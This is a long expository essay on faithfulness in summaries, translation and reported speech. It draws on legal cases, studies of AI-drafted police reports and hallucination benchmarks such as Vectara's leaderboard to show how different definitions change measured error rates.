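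Following in both directions doesn't mean that translating the output back would recover the source. Reiß and Vermeer call translation irreversible. In one of their examples, a German translator of Kipling's *The Jungle Book* rendered Indian "bullocks" as *Ochsen* (oxen), which is correct by the dictionary. But they say the Indian animal stands for gentle strength, while German readers think of an ox as stupid and possibly dangerous. They suggest *Büffel* (buffalo), which has closer associations but names a different animal. Translating *Büffel* back into English would probably not give "bullocks".

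Grammar can also force a translator to add something. The letter about Mr Ortiz doesn't specify whether Dr Lee is a man or a woman. In Spanish, Dr Lee is usually either *el doctor Lee* or *la doctora Lee*, so an ordinary translation will add a gender that isn't in the letter. A good translator would ask the hospital. A model that can't ask should mention that it had to choose, or find a wording that avoids the choice.

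### Which duties apply to a summary?

The interpreter's rule against omissions can't apply to a summary, since a summary is meant to leave things out. Most of the interpreter's other duties still apply, some in a weaker form.

| Interpreter's duty | For a summary of the letter about Mr Ortiz |
|---|---|
| Add nothing | Applies. Any background about antibiotics needs a label. |
| Omit nothing | Can't apply to the whole letter, but "may" must stay in "may be helping". |
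| Preserve the level of language | Applies to doubt and emphasis. Simpler words are fine for a patient. |
| Correct your own errors | Applies. If the summary gave the wrong day for the blood test, the correction should be explicit. |
| Report difficulties | Applies. It may be unclear whether the remark about symptoms is Dr Lee's. |

A summariser may drop whole sentences, but the rule against omission still applies to each claim the summary keeps. Any word that limits what the author is claiming has to stay. Other words can go, such as "new" in "the new antibiotic" if the patient is taking only one.

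A one-page summary of a day's testimony can't fully meet the duty to preserve hesitation by reproducing every "ah", but the experiment with mock jurors suggests that someone who reads only fluent sentences may find the witness too convincing. The summary could briefly quote an important answer and mention that the witness paused, but calling the witness "reluctant" would add an interpretation, since people also pause to remember.

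Purpose matters even more in summarising than in translation, because a summariser has to choose what to leave out. Vermeer wanted the client and the translator to agree on the purpose in detail beforehand, though he admitted that this was partly wishful thinking. People who ask a model to "summarise this" usually give it no purpose. When the client didn't specify otherwise, Vermeer assumed the obvious use, so an article for astronomers would become a translation for astronomers. By the same reasoning, a summary of a doctor's letter to ward staff should be written for ward staff and include the advice against discharge. If the model has summarised the letter for another reader, such as a pharmacist, Nord's duty to readers implies that it should tell them so.

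The duty to correct mistakes openly is perhaps the easiest to neglect. When court interpreters notice a mistake, they can correct it in front of everyone who heard it. If a model wrongly gives Friday in its summary and then Thursday in a later answer, only a reader who compares the two will notice the correction. If a nurse has already copied the summary into the patient's notes, the wrong day will stay there unless the model points out the change and the nurse fixes the notes.

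## What do witnesses and people who quote others owe the source?

Court interpreters must repeat exactly what a witness says. The witness's own duty is harder to define because nobody else can inspect the source. In the traditional oath, a witness swears to tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth". The first part closely matches a rule against falsehood, while the other two match rules against omission and addition less well.

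In a witness's oath, "the truth" rules out statements that the witness believes to be false, so an honest mistake is not perjury. Witnesses mostly answer the questions that lawyers ask, and a judge may stop one who volunteers more, so in practice "the whole truth" doesn't mean everything the witness knows. "Nothing but the truth" forbids mixing in lies, but not adding true statements, such as a fact about the crime that the witness read in a newspaper.

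Under Federal Rule of Evidence 602, which applies in US federal courts, ordinary witnesses may testify only about things they know personally. Rule 701 lets them give an opinion if it is based on what they perceived, helps the jury and needs no specialist knowledge. A visitor could probably testify that a patient seemed feverish, but not that a particular antibiotic was working.

A witness's source is what they perceived, which nobody can go back and check. A memory can change, unlike the doctor's letter, which still gives 39.4 °C after ten people have summarised it. A witness also may not notice that a detail came from someone else's account. Rule 615 therefore lets either side have witnesses kept out of the courtroom while others testify. A 2023 amendment made clear that the judge may also forbid them to read or hear about that testimony elsewhere. The official note, reprinted by Capra,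 Saltzburg and Arguello (2023) in *Evidence*, cites an appeal court's view that reading a transcript can shape later testimony as easily as hearing the words in court.

### A true answer that misleads

Samuel Bronston owned a film company with bank accounts in several countries. In 1966, he testified under oath at a hearing about the company's debts. A creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich," Bronston replied.

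Both answers were true, but Bronston had also held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, and had made deposits and written cheques totalling more than $180,000. A jury convicted him of perjury, and an appeal court upheld the verdict, ruling that a half-truth given in place of a proper answer could be a lie "by negative implication".

In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed Bronston's perjury conviction. The perjury statute applies to a witness who *states* something they do not believe, and the Court declined to extend it to what a witness implies. It accepted that a listener in casual conversation might infer from Bronston's answer that he had never had a personal account, but in court the lawyer is responsible for noticing that an answer doesn't fit the question, and one more question would have exposed the evasion. The Court also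 feared that people would be reluctant to testify if a jury could convict them for what their answers implied, since honest witnesses under pressure often answer a slightly different question from the one they heard.

The trial judge had compared Bronston to someone who enters a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how often, says five. The Supreme Court rejected the comparison. "Five" responds to the question, so the lawyer has no reason to ask again. The Court also doubted that this answer was technically true, because the truth of an answer depends on the question. By that reasoning, "27" is a false answer to "How many people died?" if 30 did.

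A footnote explains why fraud law is stricter than the law on witness testimony. Someone can commit fraud using only true statements, because the person who makes them usually also selects and arranges them. But at a trial, lawyers and the judge largely control what a witness discloses.

A model that writes a summary also chooses what to include and how to arrange it, so the reasoning in the footnote fits it better than the main ruling does. The lawyer questioning Bronston could have noticed that the answer was about the company. A nurse who reads output D, the summary containing only Dr Lee's hopeful remark, has no such clue. The nurse could ask the model a further question, but has no reason to without knowing that the letter mentions other symptoms.

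### Why courts distrust second-hand reports

Suppose a nurse testifies, "Dr Lee told me the antibiotic was working." If a lawyer offers Dr Lee's statement to prove that the antibiotic was working, it is hearsay, which is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing and offered as evidence that what it asserts is true. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. If the lawyer only wants to prove what Dr Lee told the nurse, the statement is not hearsay. This distinction resembles the one between factual correctness and faithfulness.

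A lawyer can usefully ask the nurse what Dr Lee said, but not whether it was right. Dr Lee may have misread a chart, remembered the wrong patient, lied or used "working" loosely. Normally the lawyer would explore these possibilities by cross-examining Dr Lee under oath in front of the jury.

The hearsay rule has many exceptions for statements that seem more reliable than most. One covers certain statements that damage the speaker's own interests, because people rarely say such things unless they believe them. If one out-of-court statement reports another, Rule 805 requires an exception for each. A summary of the letter about Mr Ortiz is similar, because the model reports what the letter writer reported about Dr Lee's opinion. Checking the summary against the letter shows only whether the model reported the letter accurately.

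### Completing a misleading extract

Lawyers can also mislead a jury by choosing which part of a statement to read out. Under Rule 106, if one side introduces part of a statement, the opposing side can require the introduction of any other part that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time".

In the committee note's example, a murder defendant admits that he owned the murder weapon but says in the same statement that he sold it months before the killing. If the prosecution introduces only the first half, the jury will think he admitted to owning the weapon at the time of the crime. Prosecutors can generally use a defendant's own words against him, but the rest of his statement is ordinarily hearsay when he offers it to prove that he sold the weapon. Courts used to disagree about whether the prosecution could keep the rest out for that reason.

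Since December 2023, an amendment to Rule 106 has allowed the defendant to introduce the correction despite a hearsay objection. The committee reasoned that a party that creates a false impression should not be able to use the hearsay rule to protect it. The amendment also extended the rule from writings and recordings to every kind of statement, including unrecorded speech and sign language.

The rule admits an omitted part of a statement only if the extract creates a false impression of the statement and the omitted part corrects it. A defendant who denied guilt and later confessed can't insist on including the denial merely because it contradicts the confession.

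This gives a narrower test for omissions than counting how many key facts a summary covers. In output D, the missing words "but most of his symptoms remain" clearly count as an omission, because they change how a reader understands Dr Lee's remark. The missing advice against discharge would not change how a reader understands that remark, so it counts only because output D is presented as a summary of the whole letter.

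### Words inside quotation marks

In 1983 the *New Yorker* published a long article by Janet Malcolm about Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who had lost a job at the Sigmund Freud Archives. Much of it was presented as direct quotation from Masson. He sued for libel over six passages, none of which appeared in the same form in more than 40 hours of taped interviews. Malcolm said that some conversations had not been recorded.

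In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide when an altered quotation is false. The question arose because Masson, as a public figure, had to prove that Malcolm knew the passages were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. The Court compared each passage with the tapes.

| Published quotation | What Masson said on tape | Could a jury find a material difference? |
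|---|---|---|
| Two senior analysts treated Masson like "an intellectual gigolo". | They found him "a private asset but a public liability". | Yes |
| Freud's house would have been "a place of sex, women, fun". | Freud's library was "priceless". Elsewhere, he talked of having great parties in the house. | Yes, but this was a closer question |
| He changed his middle name because "it sounded better". | He "just liked it". | No |
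| "I don't know why I put it in," about an insulting remark in a lecture. | He included it because "it was true". | Yes |
| Analysts would call him the "greatest analyst who ever lived" after Freud. | No other analyst shared his position. | Yes |
| He was "the wrong man" to ask to keep silent because it was honourable. | He said this after a plea that also offered to save face and perhaps regain the job. | Yes |

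The Court held that deliberately altering a quotation counts as knowing falsity only if it materially changes the meaning. It rejected Masson's argument that any deliberate change beyond correcting grammar should count. Journalists who work from notes have to reconstruct what people said, and even those with a tape must often edit rambling speech. The Court saw no workable way to separate tidying from other changes except by asking what the words mean to a reasonable reader.

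That meaning includes what a quotation reveals about the speaker. A reader who sees Masson quoted as boasting will think him arrogant, whether or not the boast is true. Leaving words out can also change the meaning, as in the last row of the table.

The Court also rejected the appeal court's more lenient rule, which protected any quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of the speaker's words. A writer may interpret an ambiguous source, but readers take quotation marks to mean that the words are the speaker's, not the writer's interpretation.

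Justice White, joined by Justice Scalia, thought the majority's rule was still too lenient. White argued that if Malcolm knew Masson had not said the words, attributing them to him was a knowing falsehood. Under the majority's rule, he wrote, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". A writer who isn't sure of the words can leave out the quotation marks.

White's advice suits a language model better than the majority's rule. A model that has been given a letter has the exact words, while a reporter may have only notes and a fading memory, so the model can quote the letter exactly or paraphrase it without quotation marks. A simple program can search the letter for each quotation, which is much easier than judging whether a change is material. The search wouldn't detect an accurate quotation taken out of context, which the Court recognised can also distort what someone meant.

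Libel law is too lenient to serve as a full standard of faithfulness. It covers only harm to reputation, and public figures must also prove at least recklessness. According to MTSU's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury in Masson's second trial found that some of the article's statements were false and one was defamatory, but Masson lost because the jury also found that they had not been written recklessly.

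### "She said that..."

Most reports of speech use no quotation marks, and philosophers have disagreed about how closely they must match the original. In *On Saying That* (1968), Donald Davidson analysed "Galileo said that the earth moves" as two utterances, "Galileo said that" and "The earth moves". The word "that" points to the second utterance. The report is true if something Galileo said has the same content as the second utterance, which makes Galileo and the reporter "samesayers".

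Samesaying doesn't require the same words, or even the same language. The reporter also doesn't have to agree with Galileo, because the reporter utters "The earth moves" only to show what Galileo said. Davidson's account therefore helps explain why a summary can be faithful to a false source.

In practice, people are much less strict about content. If a professor announces that everyone passed an exam, a friend can tell Mary, "The professor said you passed", even if the professor has never heard of Mary. People also reduce an hour's speech to one sentence, or replace a name with a description the speaker wouldn't have used. In *On an Alleged Connection between Indirect Speech and the Theory of Meaning* (1997), Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore used this looseness to argue that a sentence's meaning doesn't settle what its speaker can be reported as saying. The reporter's audience and purpose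 matter too. In *Insensitive Semantics* (2005), they went further and argued that a single utterance says indefinitely many things.

The report to Mary relies on a fact the source didn't state, that Mary took the exam, just as the claim about Nicklaus relies on knowing about green jackets. Relying on it is harmless because Mary knows she took the exam. No such fact would justify dropping the "may" from Dr Lee's remark.

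Cappelen and Lepore describe which reports people accept, and people can accept a report because they don't know what the speaker said. Their examples are a good argument against requiring a summary to match its source's content exactly. They give less support for letting a model report as casually as a friend would, because a friend usually knows why the listener is asking and a model often doesn't.

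### What investigators write down

Notes can be unreliable even when the note-taker tries to record every word. Lamb, Orbach and colleagues (2000), in *Accuracy of Investigators' Verbatim Notes of Their Forensic Interviews with Alleged Child Abuse Victims*, compared notes of 20 interviews with audio recordings. The investigators wrote the notes during the interviews and meant them to be verbatim. The notes left out 25% of the details the children gave about the alleged incidents and 57% of what the investigators themselves said.

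The missing questions matter because a detail that a child volunteers is generally stronger evidence than a "yes" to a leading question. The notes linked only 44% of the children's details to the right type of question. When the notes were wrong, investigators tended to have recorded details as answers to more open questions than they had asked. A reader of such a record would overestimate how freely the child had spoken, even if every answer in it was accurate.

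Twenty interviews is a small sample, and writing while questioning a child is unusually hard. The study still supports recording interviews, because a recording preserves both the question and the answer. A summary of the recording can lose the question again, so a checker should look for the question when the answer was only a "yes" or a nod.

### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Some police departments now use language models to draft officers' reports. The software can turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a first draft, which the officer must review and finish, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025).

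When a model drafts a police report from a recording, the draft can be faithful only to the recording, because the model wasn't at the scene. The finished report is supposed to be the officer's account, which the officer may have to defend in court. It should include relevant things the officer noticed that a microphone can't pick up, such as the smell of alcohol on a driver's breath.

In Heber City, Utah, a body camera picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing on a television, and AI software drafted a police report in which the officer turned into a frog. The film was on the recording, but the model treated it as part of what happened. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a blog post that recounts the incident, points out that nobody would approve such a report. It describes small changes as more worrying, such as when a suspect who reached "toward" a waistband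 is said to have reached "into" it. The audio may not show which is right unless somebody described the movement aloud.

A draft can match a transcript perfectly and still misreport what people said, because the transcript itself may be wrong. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) tested automatic transcription of body-camera footage and found that it worked well for routine traffic stops but was less accurate in chaotic scenes, where it repeated phrases or missed key details. Those are often the incidents where the wording matters most.

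Utah and California both require disclosure and a human check. Under the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report written wholly or partly with generative AI must contain a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they have reviewed it for accuracy. The California Legislature's *California SB 524*, in force since January 2026, goes further:

- The report must name each AI program used, and the officer must sign to verify that the facts are true and correct.
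- The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report.
- It must also record who used the AI and which footage the draft came from.
- Drafts do not count as the officer's statement. Only the signed report does.

EFF, a digital-rights group that supported the California bill, explains that keeping the first draft lets judges and defence lawyers see which parts came from the officer and which from the software. If they also have the footage, they can check the draft against its source. Neither check is guaranteed everywhere. According to SmarterArticles, Wyoming had no law in August 2026 that specifically required departments to keep the draft or disclose the use of AI.

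A signature is useful only if the officer has read the report carefully. Some software has a setting that inserts obvious errors into drafts, presumably to catch officers who don't read them. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have made departments publish whether they used such settings. The Senate passed the bill 28–0, but FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) shows no House vote before the Senate filed it away in March. The setting may also be a poor test, because an officer who notices an absurd sentence could still miss "into" where the draft should have "toward".

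Evaluations of the finished reports have had mixed results. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), the developers of one system had experts compare 113 pairs of reports, one written with the system and one without. The experts didn't know which was which. The assisted reports scored significantly higher on two of six measures. One of these was terminology, but using the right terms is no evidence that a report matches what happened.

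SmarterArticles describes a less favourable study from May 2026 by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues. Ninety-two experienced police supervisors rated 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, a product of the body-camera company Axon. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th, but did no better than chance at identifying which reports had involved AI. These ratings can't replace a comparison with the recordings, and 20 reports from one product is a small sample. Still, supervisors like these are normally expected to catch bad reports.

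The software may not save time either. Officers who used the system in the developers' study estimated that it saved them about 22 minutes per report. But Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, write that studies have found no time savings and that errors can get through even when officers review the drafts. Anchorage's police department dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, and the headline of Techdirt's account, *Anchorage Police Department* (2025), states that such reports "don't save time". Checking each draft against the recording and their own memory may take officers most of the time the software saves.

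Reading the draft may also change what the officer remembers. Courts keep witnesses away from each other's testimony for this reason, but an officer who starts from an AI draft reads another account before writing their own. If the draft describes the suspect reaching into a waistband, the officer may come to remember it that way and sign the report believing it. A department could reduce this risk by having officers write down what they remember before they see the draft. Neither California's law nor Utah's requires this, so a defence lawyer may be able to compare the draft with the recording but not with the officer's original memory.

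## How much does the definition change a measured error rate?

VeriGray is a set of labelled summary sentences from Ding and colleagues. About 15% of the sentences were unfaithful, and another 9% depended on outside knowledge. The same labels therefore give an error rate of about 15% if true additions are acceptable and about 24% if no additions are allowed.

Many published rates count whole summaries instead of sentences, under the all-or-nothing rule. If each sentence has the same chance *e* of being an error, and errors occur independently, the share of *n*-sentence summaries that fail is:

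> 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Sentences in the summary | Summaries that fail, e = 15% | Summaries that fail, e = 24% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 24% |
| 2 | 28% | 42% |
| 5 | 56% | 75% |
| 10 | 80% | 94% |

VeriGray's summaries average about five sentences. If errors were independent, sentence error rates of 15% and 24% would mean that 56% and 75% of five-sentence summaries contain at least one error. Those figures are too high because errors cluster. A model that misunderstands an article will often get several sentences wrong, while its summary of an easier article has no errors. If every summary were either entirely right or entirely wrong, only 15% and 24% would contain errors, so the real figures lie somewhere in between.

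The choice of standard matters more for GPT-5. About 6% of its sentences are unfaithful, and another 16% are mostly Out-Dependent. On the same assumptions, 27% of its five-sentence summaries would fail if only unfaithful sentences counted as errors, and 71% would fail if the other 16% counted too.

These figures exclude omissions. If one in five of the summaries that passed had left out a main point, the failure rate for *e* = 15% would rise from 56% to about 65%. Ignoring omissions also favours short summaries, since a model can lower its failure rate by writing two sentences instead of five.

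### The same answers under two definitions

Researchers need labelled answers to test hallucination detectors. They usually have a model answer quiz questions from memory, then use a program to label each answer by comparing it with a short reference answer. The model never sees the reference, so the reference is not a source in the usual sense, but the program uses it like one. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), a University of Helsinki study, examined what such programs measure.

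The study defines two labels, each of which is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. With R for the reference and s for a claim in the answer, they are:

> y_faith = 1 if, for at least one claim s, R ⊭ s
>
> y_fact = 1 if, for at least one claim s, R ⊨ ¬s, or s is specific and false

The label y_faith is 1 if an answer makes any claim that the reference doesn't support. y_fact is 1 only if the answer contradicts the reference or gives a false specific, such as a wrong name or date. Suppose the question is what colour the sky is on a clear day, the reference is "Blue", and a model answers "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean." The added detail makes y_faith 1, but y_fact is 0 because the detail is true. If a model says the capital of France is "Paris, founded in 1887", both labels are 1. Leaving something out is not an error under y_fact, and even "I am not sure" gets a 0.

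Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three well-known collections and had three small models answer each one. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for y_fact, looking up facts when the reference wasn't enough to decide. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 271 (Cohen's kappa of 0.808).

Seven judge models then labelled the same answers. One prompt told them to flag any claim that the reference did not support and not to use outside knowledge. Another told them to flag contradictions and false specifics, and stated that correct details missing from the reference are not hallucinations. The human annotator had found hallucinations in 45% of the answers. The published error counts give these shares for the judges:

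| Judge model | Flagged when told to look for unsupported claims | Flagged when told to look for contradictions and false specifics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 42% |
| GPT-5-nano | 58% | 42% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B | 57% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49% | 44% |

With GPT-5.4 as the judge, switching from the strict prompt to the second one nearly halved the measured error rate. Under the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 99% of the answers by Mistral-7B, the most verbose of the three models, and its agreement with the human labels was barely above chance (kappa 0.02). Under the second prompt, kappa was 0.62. A lower rate isn't always more accurate, though, since Llama-3-8B under the second prompt missed 260 of the 401 answers that the annotator had marked as hallucinated.

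Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed. Valjakka and colleagues don't identify the reason, but the strict prompt was explicit, so GPT-5.4 may have followed it more literally. Claude's labels were closer to what the annotator was looking for but probably further from the prompt's instructions. Replacing one judge with the other would therefore in effect change the definition, even if the prompt stayed the same.

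The two prompts also differed in layout, since only the second contained a decision tree. To separate the effects, the researchers wrote a short and a structured version of each and ran all four with GPT-5-mini:

| | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flag unsupported claims | κ = 0.41 | κ = 0.31 |
| Flag contradictions and false specifics | κ = 0.71 | κ = 0.74 |

Changing the criterion changed the label of about a third of the answers. Changing only the layout changed 4% of labels under the factual criterion and 10% under the strict one, where the structured version did worse.

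A further experiment tested whether harmless additions caused the false alarms. The researchers took answers that both annotators had judged correct and deleted everything except the core answer. For example, when asked which city the River Yarra runs through, one model had added that Melbourne is Victoria's capital, while the reference answer was just "Melbourne". The deletions cut the average answer from 48 words to 16. Under the strict prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 52.9% of the 138 full answers but only 23.2% of the shortened ones. Additions therefore explain more than half of these false alarms, but not all.

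Older, cheaper labelling methods produce error rates that differ even more. A model trained to recognise entailment flagged 96% of the 900 answers, while ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording, flagged 30% with a cut-off tuned on part of the human labels. The cut-off is also part of the definition. When the researchers lowered the entailment model's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.01, the value that best matched the annotator's labels, the model flagged 52%.

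These count as errors only under y_fact. The study has no human labels for y_faith, so we can't tell how well the judges applied the strict prompt. The answers also came from small models, and 258 answers were cut off by a length limit. Judges agreed less with the annotator on those. None of this weakens the comparison between prompts, because each judge labelled the same answers under both.

### The Vectara leaderboard

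Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from documents, runs a widely cited public ranking of models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. The current version uses more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Its prompt asks for a summary that uses only the given passage and adds, "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge."

The leaderboard applies a no-addition standard, which forbids both inferences and common knowledge. This is stricter than the entailment standard, which allows inferences. For example, a model following the no-addition standard could not describe a temperature of 39.4 °C as a fever.

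Vectara's detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, so a summary with one unsupported sentence counts the same as one with six. The rate doesn't measure omissions. The prompt tells models to keep the passage's tone, but HHEM scores factual support and isn't designed to check tone.

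When Vectara launched this version in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model that had just come out, was at 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. The rate counts true additions as well as fabrications, and a model with more knowledge has more to add, so these results don't show that stronger models fabricate more.

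Vectara found evidence of this in its own results. On the older version of the leaderboard, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 14.3%, and its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, had 3.9%. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* describes how five people reviewed summaries of 50 articles for which the detector had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. They used FaithBench's "benign" label for additions that a reader would accept.

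| | Summaries with a hallucination | Only benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 of 50 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 of 50 | 7 | 12 |

R1 did more than twice as badly as V3 when every addition was counted, but the two were almost level when benign additions were left out. In one benign addition, R1 called *Weekly Idol* a "South Korean" television show, which is true but wasn't in the passage. Vectara attributes this to R1 "overhelping". The sample can't show what share of R1's 14.3% was harmless, because it includes only articles on which the detector had rated the two models differently. Vectara acknowledges that this may have inflated the benign share.

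Some of the benign cases are also debatable. An article reported that police had found plants in "an elaborate grow house" and arrested a man. R1 wrote that it was a cannabis grow house. Most readers would guess the same, but the summary adds the name of a drug to a report of somebody's arrest.

Vectara then compared its detector, HHEM, with judge models. HHEM agreed with the reviewers on 88% of R1's summaries, while a judge model with a simple prompt agreed on only 14%. These figures mostly reflect how readily each one flags a summary. Since 46 of the 50 summaries contained a hallucination by the strict count, a program that flagged everything would have scored 92%. On V3's summaries, where the labels were more mixed, HHEM scored 70% and the simple judge 63%. Vectara sells HHEM and presented the results as a reason to choose it over a judge model, but they support that choice only for a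 customer who wants to catch true additions.

### When the ranking changes

A stricter definition would matter less if it raised every model's error rate by the same amount. Bao and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, counted FaithBench's summaries in three ways. The narrowest count includes only summaries with an "unwanted" hallucination, the next adds those with a "questionable" one, and the widest adds those with a benign one. The table shows five of the ten models, with their ranks among all ten.

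| Model | Unwanted | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% (1st) | 52% (1st) | 66% (joint 2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% (2nd) | 54% (2nd) | 62% (1st) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% (3rd) | 56% (3rd) | 67% (4th) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (4th) | 62% (5th) | 84% (joint 7th) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52% (5th) | 59% (4th) | 66% (joint 2nd) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from fourth to joint seventh when benign additions count as errors, because a benign addition was the worst fault in 21% of its summaries. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest and weakest of the commercial models, comes first on the widest count. Some gaps between models are tiny. Claude and Llama 3.1 70B, for example, differ by about one summary on the narrowest count. But Claude's fall is too large for one or two summaries to explain.

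### FACTS Grounding and commercial checks

Vectara's *DeepSeek R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek V3* says that FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, averages the verdicts of three judge models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Averaging makes a score depend less on any one judge, which the Helsinki results suggest is worthwhile, but it doesn't help if all three miss the same error.

TRIVIA+, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built at Amazon, defines faithfulness much as FACTS does. Annotators gave each sentence in an answer one of four labels. "Supported" and "Supplementary" sentences count as faithful, and "Contradicted" and "Not Mentioned" sentences count as unfaithful. In principle, a fact that the source never mentions is an error unless an annotator considers it supplementary. Because the labels apply only to sentences in the answer, they don't record what the answer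 left out.

A judge model may apply a definition more leniently than it is written. When Vectara gave a judge a prompt from the FACTS benchmark, the judge agreed with the human reviewers on only 17% of R1's summaries, apparently because it accepted most of the benign additions. Another prompt from the same benchmark, which told the judge to go through the summary sentence by sentence, raised that to 78% but lowered agreement on V3's summaries from 67% to 62%. Switching from the first prompt to the second would therefore move a score from close to a tolerant standard to close to a strict one.

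Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell groundedness checks, services that compare a model's answer with the documents behind it. A customer can find out how such a service treats additions and omissions by sending it a few sentences with a known status. With the letter about Mr Ortiz as the source, four outputs are enough for a start:

| Output sent to the service | No-addition standard | Standard that allows true additions |
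|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics do not act on viruses. | Flag | Pass |
| Antibiotics act on viruses. | Flag | Flag |
| He had a fever on Monday. | Disputed | Pass |
| Dr Lee thinks the new antibiotic may be helping. (whole summary) | Pass | Pass |

A service that flags both sentences about viruses is applying the no-addition standard. One that flags only the false sentence is checking truth as well as support, and one that passes both is missing additions. A service that passes the last output isn't checking for omissions. The customer should repeat the test at the cut-off they intend to use, and with several documents, because the result for one sentence could be a fluke.

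### Which published rates can be compared?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest share of unfaithful sentences in VeriGray, at 3%, yet 84% of its summaries were unfaithful by FaithBench's broadest definition. Both figures can be right because VeriGray's is a share of sentences and excludes true information that isn't in the source, while FaithBench's is a share of whole summaries and includes it. FaithBench also consists of deliberately difficult cases, so its rates don't describe a model's ordinary work.

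TRIVIA+ has a similar bias. Chen and colleagues kept only questions where one model's answer shared very little wording with the expected one, to give their annotators more hallucinations to find. This makes the dataset a better test of detectors, but its overall hallucination rate of 35% is a poor estimate of how often models hallucinate.

Comparing scores from different versions of the same leaderboard can mislead, because a model whose rate rose from 2% to 8% between versions may not have changed. According to Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the August 2025 rankings used version 2.1 of the detector, and earlier ones used version 1.0. The later relaunch introduced new articles and a new prompt, and rates rose sharply.

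The safest comparison is between models in the same release of the same test, with the same articles, prompt, judge and cut-off. Even then, refusals can distort it. Vectara excludes articles that a model declines to summarise from that model's hallucination rate, and its chart of the top 25 models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%. Suppose a model would get 100 of 1,000 summaries wrong. If it refuses 50 of those 100 articles and summarises the rest, its rate falls from 10% to 5.3% and it still qualifies for the chart. To compare models, a reader needs their hallucination rates, answer rates and average summary lengths, all of which Vectara publishes.

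Such a comparison shows only which model does better by the test's own standard. If one model scores 4% on Vectara's leaderboard and another 12%, the first is probably the better choice for someone who wants nothing added to the source. Someone who only wants to avoid false statements can't choose between them from those scores, and would have to read a sample of the flagged summaries, as Vectara's reviewers did for DeepSeek-R1.

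## How does the definition shape the oversight of deployed systems?

A hospital that buys a summarising tool rarely has the staff to test it as thoroughly as a benchmark would, so it relies mostly on the seller's figures. In 2024 the Texas attorney general challenged some figures of this kind.

### One in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patient records for hospital staff. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit. The Texas attorney general's office alleged that such figures were probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces denied wrongdoing, and the two sides settled without a financial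 penalty.

Under the settlement, Pieces must disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. It must also tell customers more explicitly how its products could lead to harm. The agreement lasts five years, and Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it focused solely on the company's hallucination rate.

A rate of "fewer than 1 in 100,000" means little unless the company specifies what it is counting. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by then. If the rate is a share of summaries, fewer than about 54 of them contained a severe hallucination. If it is a share of sentences, and each summary has 20, there could be more than a thousand severe hallucinations. The rate also depends on someone's judgment of what counts as "severe", such as whether the wrong day for a blood test qualifies.

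It is also unclear whether omissions count. Kelley Drye quotes a definition of hallucination as an output that is "incorrect or misleading". Output D, the summary of the doctor's letter that includes only Dr Lee's hopeful remark, is misleading, so it could count under that definition, but a reviewer who looks only for false sentences would pass it.

A rate this low is expensive to verify. If reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe hallucination, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000 only if:

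> (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This requires about 300,000 summaries. At five minutes each, the review would take 25,000 hours.

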